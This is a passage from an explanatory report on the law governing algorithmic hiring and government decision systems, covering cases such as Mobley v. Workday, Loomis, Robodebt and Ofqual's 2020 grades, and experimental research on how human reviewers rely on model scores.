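Applicants and employees can also challenge human discretion. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court allowed a disparate impact claim against promotions that supervisors had decided subjectively. If an employer shows that its recruiter ignored the score, it would be harder for an applicant to prove that the score caused a disparity, but the applicant could then challenge the recruiter's own practice. If the score and the recruiter's judgment cannot be analysed separately, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.

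An employer that finds a disparity can't correct it by adding points for one race or giving each sex its own cut-off, because Title VII prohibits such adjustments to employment tests. The employer could instead remove a factor that doesn't predict performance, or lengthen the shortlist for everyone. Scores from a model trained on recruiters' past choices instead of job performance are particularly hard to defend.

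The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give these cases the lowest possible priority. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, would close its pending charges based solely on disparate impact. This reduces the risk of a federal investigation, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue once they have filed a charge with the Commission and received permission to go to court. States can also enforce their own laws, and the rules in California and Illinois explicitly cover AI tools.

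### Mobley v. Workday: can the vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and its customers made the hiring decisions. SCHUFA had made a similar argument about its credit scores.

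In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the central claims to proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She distinguished this alleged role from that of a tool that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. The ruling suggests that a vendor takes on more legal risk as its software does more of the choosing, regardless of how its contract describes the output.

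In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, so other applicants aged 40 and over could be invited to join. Workday had objected that its customers used the tools in different ways, but Lin thought the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older people. The group could be very large, since Workday cited 1.1 billion rejected applications over the period in its filings.

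Neither ruling found that Workday discriminated, and the applicants had yet to prove that its software, rather than the employers' own decisions, caused the disparity. The case still gives vendors a reason to keep data on how their tools affect different groups. An employer with only a few hundred applicants might struggle to analyse those effects itself.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: is a fit score a consumer report?

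Credit-reporting law gives each applicant rights without the proof of a pattern that discrimination law requires. Besides credit reports, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates reports about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency supplies for employment purposes.

An employer must tell an applicant that it may obtain a consumer report on her and get her written permission. Before rejecting her even partly because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors with the agency that produced the report, which normally has 30 days to investigate. An employer can't avoid these duties by having a recruiter weigh the report against an interview, because the rejection would still be based partly on the report.

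Erin Kistler and another applicant sued Eightfold, a vendor of hiring software, in a California court in January 2026. They allege that the company collects information about applicants, scores how likely they are to suit a job on a scale from 0 to 5, and sends the results to employers without the protections the law requires. Eightfold denies gathering data from social media and says that its platform uses information provided by candidates or its customers.

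The case depends largely on whether Eightfold, like a reporting agency, assembles or evaluates information to supply reports to others, or only provides software that employers use to analyse their own applications. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, supported a broad reading of the law in its 2024 guidance on algorithmic hiring scores, but withdrew that guidance in May 2025. If the applicants' theory succeeds, many people could see and dispute a score before an employer rejects them, which would be more useful than the explanation under Colorado's law, which can come up to 30 days later.

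Colorado's August draft anticipated some overlap with the federal law. In one example, an employer used a tool that drew on a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The other 77 would receive notices under the federal law, and the employer would not need to send a second notice if the first included the extra information Colorado requires.

### One ranked list under each law

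Suppose the company from the European example also hires in Colorado, California, New York City and Illinois, and is large enough for every law to apply. Its recruiter again rejects 90 of the top 100 applicants after reading their applications carefully, and rejects the other 900 without opening theirs.

| Law | The 90 rejected after a careful reading | The 900 rejected unread | Main duties where the law applies |
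|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Presumed covered, but the company can use records of the reading to rebut this | Covered, with no real review to cite in rebuttal | Notice, explanation, correction of facts, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| California privacy regulations | Outside, if the recruiter meets the three-part test | Covered | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal unless an exception applies |
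| California Civil Rights Council rules | Covered | Covered | No unlawful discrimination, and four years of records |
| California SB 947 | Outside, because it concerns discipline and dismissal | Outside | None for this list |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Outside if considered alone, unless the score outweighed every other criterion or overruled them | Covered, because the score was the only factor | Yearly bias audit of the tool, published summary and notice |
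| Illinois Human Rights Act | Covered | Covered | Notice, and no discriminatory effect |
| Title VII | Covered | Covered | Justification for any disparate impact |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Covered if the score is a consumer report and contributed to the rejection | Covered if the score is a consumer report | Permission, a copy before rejection and a chance to dispute errors |

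## Duties of public agencies that rely on models

A public agency that ranks job applicants must follow most of the same discrimination laws as a private employer. But agencies also imprison people, stop their benefits and take money from their wages, and the people affected can't go to a competitor. Constitutional and administrative law therefore impose further duties on the state. An agency needs legal authority for what it does, and it usually must give people a fair chance to dispute a decision. If a statute gives an official discretion, the official must exercise it.

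### Officials must use their own discretion

English courts do not allow an official to hand a discretionary decision to somebody else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

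The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Regulations required an immigration appeals board to use its own judgment about suspending deportations. Joseph Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted deported. The Court held that Accardi should have a chance to prove that the list had settled his case in advance.

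An official who follows a score whatever the file contains is acting as the housing minister did. Officials may still have a policy of giving weight to a score, as long as they will listen to reasons for departing from that policy. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry refused a grant to a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders, because the cylinders cost about £20 each and the ministry's policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry had been willing to consider arguments for an exception.

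A sudden change in outcomes can be clearer evidence than a low override rate that officials have stopped using their discretion. After US immigration authorities stopped their risk tool from recommending release, the New York office's release rate for people it considered low-risk fell from about 47% to 3%. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge ordered the office to consider each person individually.

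These cases matter less when the law leaves officials no discretion to hand over to software. If a statute fixes exactly who gets a benefit and how much, software can decide claims as long as it applies the correct rule.

### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge should not have considered his risk score at all. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the scores.

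The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld Loomis's sentence but barred judges from using algorithmic scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

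The court also required written warnings in any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores. The warnings must state that the developer keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. They must also state that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that it was built for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

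The limits are hard to apply together. A judge may consider the score when asking whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but if the choice is between probation and prison, the answer largely determines whether the offender goes to prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected that despite the instructions, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely.

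The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it looks. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites both the score and the defendant's record may be counting the same arrests twice. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded, partly from the sentencing judge's own account, that he had given the score little or no weight. His account may have been accurate, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had little idea how far they had followed a model, and a judge may not know either.

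Loomis also complained that he couldn't challenge a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the number of times police had arrested him. Checking them would help him find a wrong fact, but not a mistake in how the software turned the facts into a score.

### Scores that teachers could not check

A federal court in Texas took secrecy more seriously a year later. From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated each teacher's "value-added" score. The district then divided the score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and sorted the results into five ratings. A teacher with a result of −2.01 was rated "well below" average and one with −1.99 only "below", although an expert for the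 teachers saw no meaningful difference.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected the district's defence that a teacher's score was only one factor in a dismissal. The district had made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Smith said it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score under those policies.

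The scores did not decide every case. In the three years to 2014, according to the district's figures, between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective left, far below its target of 85%. But a score can still decide whether a teacher loses their job, and four teachers received letters that gave low scores as a reason for their proposed dismissal.

The central problem was that nobody outside SAS could check the calculation. The district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them even with more access than a teacher would get. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and could alter everyone else's score.

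Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests, after the laboratory had destroyed the samples they needed to dispute the results. He held that the teachers, too, needed a way to test the evidence. They had no right to SAS's trade secrets, but if a secret algorithm made a fair hearing impossible, the district would have to give up the policy.

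The ruling let this claim proceed without finally deciding it. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge.

Smith dismissed the argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be constitutional. On that question, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas required only a rational link to a legitimate aim, which even a "blunt" tool can have. Due process therefore gave the teachers more protection against miscalculated scores than against a bad choice of what to measure. It protected them because their contracts gave them a legal interest in keeping their jobs, which applicants for public jobs usually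 lack.

### Robodebt and the wrong rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used software to calculate welfare debts from a rule that had no legal basis. Welfare payments depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only annual figures. The welfare agency's system divided the annual income by 26 and compared the average with what people had reported.

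Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. It would calculate a debt even though she had told the truth and the arithmetic was correct.

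Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt shifted this work to recipients, who had to explain the difference online, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't respond or had no records, the government could treat the average as proof of their income. In 2019 the government conceded in a test case that averaging alone could not establish the debt.

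The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and reported that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

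Under Robodebt, the government had no legal authority to claim debts based on averaged income alone, and having clerks approve them would not have changed that. Officials needed to settle that legal question before they built the system.

### Michigan's automated findings of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The software checked for conflicts between claimants' and employers' records, and sometimes spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. When it found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits. The state then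 took money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. About 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of nearly 23,000 in which staff had played some part. The software may have sent staff a different kind of case, so the difference between these rates doesn't show how many errors staff prevented. But a 44% error rate in fraud findings is indefensible even when staff are involved.

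Lawsuits over the system have cost the state $75 million, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. That figure does not include the harm to people who lost wages or went bankrupt while waiting for the agency to correct its mistake.

### Human decisions in the Dutch benefits affair

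In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a model from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that lacking Dutch nationality raised a person's score, and that staff got no explanation of why a case had received a high score.

The staff could request documents and stop payments. If they found a fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. For years the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law.

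The model was only part of the affair, because fraud teams also pursued whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 condemned the conduct of the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned a month later. Human decisions made the harm worse. A fairer score would have changed which families the tax authority investigated, but those families would still have faced ruinous demands for small mistakes.

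Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that agencies should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate. If an agency does use one, the people overseeing it need real power to change, suspend or end its use, along with time, training and relevant information. Benefit recipients should have a say in adopting and designing the system. This approach resembles Green's proposal that institutions justify a model before using it. It addresses the Australian and Dutch failures better than adding a reviewer to each case would, because a clerk or official handling a single case could not have fixed the rule behind the system.

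The same report acknowledges that there is little research on what effective oversight of benefits systems looks like. It also treats simple rule-based software as AI, because mistakes in either can affect many people at once and be hard to trace, dispute or fix. Some governments define AI more narrowly, so their safeguards might not cover a system like Robodebt.

### Models behind general policy

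Agencies also use models to set general rules, such as limits on pollution or on how long truckers may drive. The people affected don't get individual hearings, but the agency normally has to publish its proposal and consider comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts generally defer to an agency's technical judgement, but they check how it used the model.

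An agency has to disclose its model's assumptions in time for people to criticise them. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that let truckers drive 11 hours a day instead of 10, because the regulator had not revealed an important part of its crash-risk model until it published the final rule. The regulator then published its analysis, which let critics look for mistakes, but it kept the 11-hour limit.

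A model also needs a rational relation to the facts. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the same court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a general air pollution model for a chemical used in making plastics. The model treated the chemical as a gas, although it is solid at ordinary temperatures. If critics raise a serious objection like this, the agency has to answer it and defend its method.

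The court had set out the underlying principle in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about forecasts for coal-fired power stations. It expected agencies to admit uncertainty and insisted that responsibility for the policy stay "with the agency rather than the computer".

These duties can also protect individuals when an agency uses one algorithm to decide many cases. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. A state judge blocked the system in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The residents could challenge the rule itself without first showing that it had miscalculated each person's care.

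The UK government relies more on internal checks. Its *Aqua Book*, first published in 2015, is guidance on analysis and modelling that the Treasury wrote after modelling mistakes contributed to the collapse of a rail franchise competition. It gives separate roles to the person who commissions the analysis, the analyst and the person who assures its quality, all of whom should consider whether the checks match the risk.

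The book also distinguishes verification, checking that a model does what its designers intended, from validation, checking that it suits the question. Robodebt would have passed verification because its division was correct, but it would have failed validation because average income does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic forced England to cancel exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a model to set grades. Schools submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, generally those with more than 15 pupils, the model did not use the predicted grades. It estimated how many pupils should get each grade, mainly from the school's recent results and the pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades in rank order.

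If the model gave a class of 20 two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds, the third-ranked pupil got a B, however good her work was. An outstanding pupil could miss a top grade because few earlier pupils at her school had earned one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be higher, and this helped private schools.

Teachers influenced the outcome through their rankings, but nobody checked a pupil's final grade against their work. About 39% of grades at A-level, the exams that largely determine university places, were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils could not appeal simply because they disagreed with the ranking. After protests, the government abandoned the model's lower grades on 17 August 2020, four days after publishing the results, and let pupils keep the grades their teachers had predicted.

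The model did keep national results close to those of earlier years, which was one of its aims. After the reversal to teachers' grades, about 38% of A-level entries received an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. The teachers' grades avoided one unfairness but created another, between pupils who finished school in different years. A validation test that checked only national totals would have missed the problem for individual pupils, and Ofqual needed a workable way to correct individual grades before publishing them.

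### The US federal rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main AI rules for civilian federal agencies in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo replaced one from the Biden administration, but *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of work by researchers, advocates and industry. M-25-21 appears to remain in force. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) refers agencies to it, and the government's personnel office was still applying it in August 2026.

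The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects things like someone's rights, job or access to public services. AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects and have someone who did not develop the system review that assessment. They must also train operators, monitor the results, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal.

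Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements, but must justify the waiver in writing, renew it yearly and report it to OMB. The agency must generally publish a summary.

M-25-21 does not cover systems that only apply rules written by people, so it would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging formula. This is a serious gap because such a formula can harm many people. The memo also gives the public no enforceable rights. A benefits recipient could not sue an agency merely for skipping a test the memo requires, but could still rely on the constitution, the programme's statute or the Administrative Procedure Act.

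Agencies' duties depend heavily on how they interpret "principal basis". Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop found that the number of these uses disclosed as high-impact varied substantially between agencies.

Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies in August 2026 that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work provides a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT objects that a recommendation about a candidate can still have a large effect on who gets the job.

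Anex-Ries has the stronger argument. The experiments on recruiters showed that people can follow a biased recommendation even when they have access to all the evidence. Under OPM's interpretation, an agency may skip the required testing because an official reviews the output, but testing is how the agency would find out whether that review works. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* requires written notice to the chief AI officer when an agency decides that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. This creates a record, but the record may only describe the review, without evidence that it catches mistakes.

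*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a directive in effect since September 2026. It lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, one of which covers improper use of AI to predict people's future behaviour. Tom Bowman of CDT criticises the lack of independent review, public notice and an expiry date for these waivers. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the department should have to follow OMB's reporting and renewal rules when it waives one of the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Those rules offer less protection when it waives a prohibition that exists only in its own directive.

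States such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are also writing rules, with measures that include inventories, impact assessments and human review (Spatola, 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*). Spatola, a social psychologist, warns that tools designed to save time can make officials worse reviewers. In his research, people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became less able to notice even obvious errors.

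### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. It includes rule-based software, so a Canadian system like Robodebt would not be exempt for being simple. Before using a system, a federal department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the results.

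| Impact level | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A human |

The level also determines, among other things, how much outside review the system needs and how fully the department must explain decisions. At every level, people must have a way to challenge a decision.

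The questionnaire converts the risks into a percentage, and Level III begins above 50%. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. With that reduction, a system that scores 55% would fall from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer be required to have a human make the final decision. The reduction could be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department answers the questionnaire itself and can earn points for plans it has yet to carry out.

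Basing the human's role on the stakes is simple and directs attention to the decisions that can do the most harm. But the research on bail judges showed that high stakes do not make officials better at correcting a model, so a department at Level III still has to find out whether its staff improve the decisions.

### Reform in Australia

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a general legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way for people to seek review. It also wanted agencies to explain their systems in plain language and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. It proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations, some only in principle, and began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

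A narrower reform, already law, takes effect on 10 December 2026. Agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act will then have to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so it can cover a score that an official considers before deciding. A benefits recipient will be able to learn from the policy that the agency uses such a program, but not how the program calculated her debt.

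## Designing a human review that can change the outcome

An organisation that has to provide human review must still decide when the reviewer sees the score, what else she sees, how long she gets and what she must do to disagree. The law settles few of these questions. Green points out that policies exclude rubber-stamping from meaningful oversight but set no standard for judging whether a particular arrangement qualifies.

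*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer needs causal power, meaning she can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the case and the system to see when and how to step in. She also needs self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly. A recruiter who may reverse any rejection but sees only a fit score has causal power but lacks epistemic access. If she also has to fill vacancies quickly, she may prefer not to look for mistakes.

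On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. An employer that blames a reviewer for missing a bad score should therefore be able to show that she had the authority, information and attention to catch it. Article 14 of the AI Act can't guarantee this, since it mostly covers how developers build the system. The conditions don't define how much knowledge or attention is enough, so an organisation has to look at evidence on each design choice.

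### Judging before or after seeing the score

A reviewer who sees the score first may anchor on it, so her own estimate stays too close to it. The obvious remedy is to make her record a judgment before she sees the score.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the point at which reviewers see an AI tool's assessment affects their judgments. They recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, and each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the tool's assessment together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the tool flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%.

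Radiologists in both groups took about three minutes an image on average, and judging first didn't improve accuracy. On findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, those who judged first did slightly better when the tool was wrong (66% right against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). The tool was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so ignoring it tended to make them less accurate. Yet those who judged first revised only 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the tool's assessment after seeing it.

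In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment, only 43% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment from the start.

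Only 25 of the 150 participants fully accepted the AI's mistake, while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between what the evidence supported and the AI's assessment. A larger experiment with nine cases gave much the same result. The AI still influenced participants' final judgments even though they had first judged the evidence without it.

Results from other studies are also mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite three studies of judging first. It reduced reliance on wrong advice in one, marginally improved accuracy in another and made no difference in the third. A reviewer who judges first may also stick with a wrong answer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they adopted a conflicting answer from the AI, even after accounting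 for whether the AI was right.

Recording a judgment before seeing the score makes most sense when the reviewer has information the model lacks, because her independent view then adds the most. The organisation also needs a rule for disagreements, since people who resolve them alone tend to either ignore the score or drift towards it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor or a committee should make the final decision in these cases. If the reviewer's judgment differs from the model's in 15% of 400 weekly cases, that adds 60 reviews a week, so an organisation may be able to do this only for the most serious decisions.

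### Numbers, bands and ranges

Little research seems to directly compare presenting scores as a number, a band such as "high risk" or a ranked list. The X-ray experiment offers some indirect evidence, because the radiologists saw the tool's estimate of how likely a finding was and, from 60% upwards, a red flag as well. Among radiologists who saw the tool's output from the start, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at 60%, even though findings just above and just below that line should be nearly alike.

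Among those who judged first, it jumped by 11 points. They hardly ever revised their judgments, so the flag can't explain most of that smaller jump, and its real effect on the other group was probably closer to 13 points. A label can influence people who already have the number, as the word "high" influenced judges in Kentucky. A band is quicker to read than a number, but whoever sets its boundaries gains some control over the decisions.

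A precise number looks more certain than it is. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict admission to a selective American university, using the same method but training them on slightly different years of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The average gap was about 1.5 points.

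For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, admissions officers saw the score from a randomly chosen model. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little effect on the officers' decisions.

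That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error allows for an effect of one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment also doesn't show whether officers ignored the score or used it but treated small differences as noise. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus and never used it as a cut-off, so officers might react more strongly to an explicit recommendation.

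The officers saw a single score, not a range, so the experiment doesn't show how experts respond when a screen displays uncertainty. It does give a good reason to display uncertainty. If two equally defensible models score an applicant at 5 and 7, the reviewer should know both scores.

Evidence on such displays is encouraging but limited. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. *First Impressions* (2026) cites another experiment, on housing estimates, in which a model's confidence score helped people judge how far to trust the model. However, Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent.

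Another method uses the model's uncertainty to determine whether a person makes the decision. The model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, that answer takes effect, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate. But nobody reviews the cases with a single answer, so an employer in the EU would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR to reject applicants this way.

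### Explanations and prompts to think

Marusich and colleagues tested whether a written explanation helps a reviewer spot a bad recommendation. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that was right roughly 70% of the time on these tasks. Some also saw the model's explanation, written in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

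The explanations didn't make people more accurate. People who read neutral explanations followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

An organisation that measures only accuracy could mistake greater reliance on a model for better judgement. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a new explanation makes reviewers 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. In every 100 cases, reviewers gain 7.5 right decisions by following good advice and lose 2.5 by following bad advice. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, though the reviewers are no better at spotting mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with a model that was also right 75% of the time, found nearly this pattern. Different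 ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

Expertise offers some protection against a model's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong AI labels led tutors to a wrong answer 66% of the time and laypeople 76% of the time. But when the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

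Prompting reviewers to think through a case seems to work better than explaining the score to them. A system can withhold its advice until the reviewer asks for it, or delay it while she considers the case. According to Fogliato and colleagues, such designs have improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but also slowed decisions. *First Impressions* also cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

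Sterz and colleagues note that people are less willing to accept a system that forces them to think. A reviewer with hundreds of cases will probably also learn to click through any prompt that appears every time. It would be better to show prompts only when a case is near a cut-off or her first judgment conflicts with the score, and to ask something she can answer only from the file, such as which document most strongly supports the opposite decision.

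### Giving the reviewer something to check against

A prompt won't help much if the reviewer has no independent evidence. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to forecast how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Each participant had nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended forecast. One group of 184 could adjust the recommendation before submitting it.

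People who could change the recommendations adjusted 63% of them, so they weren't simply approving whatever they were given. But they adjusted the least accurate quarter of recommendations less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%), and made smaller changes when they did. Their final forecasts were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't make changes.

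The participants had the same facts as the model and got no feedback, so they had no way to spot a teenager who had done much better than her profile suggested. A reviewer who sees only the data behind a score is in the same position. She needs primary evidence, such as the interview recording or the letter from a former employer, and preferably some that the model never used. Green warns that even then people tend to concentrate on whatever the algorithm emphasises, which is another reason to show reviewers the evidence before the score.

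Reviewers also have to know what mistakes look like. Sterz and colleagues report that seeing a system's errors in training can help people recognise them later, but exposure alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Starting with three wrong figures made them no better at catching later errors. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

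A trainer could collect real cases in which a hiring model misread a career break or confused two employers, and teach reviewers which details in the file revealed each mistake. The organisation would have to repeat the training whenever a new version of the model made different mistakes.

Reviewers need a reason to use what they know. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates, and who may neglect fairness when the two duties conflict. Giving the fairness check to someone else would avoid this conflict but require paying another salary. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, recommends stimulating work that gives reviewers autonomy and a chance to master the task. Bored reviewers may even override a system just to feel needed.

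### Making disagreement no harder than agreement

If reviewers must give a written reason only when they override the model, its advice becomes close to a default, as with a release matrix. The more burdensome it is to disagree, the closer the advice comes to being a default.

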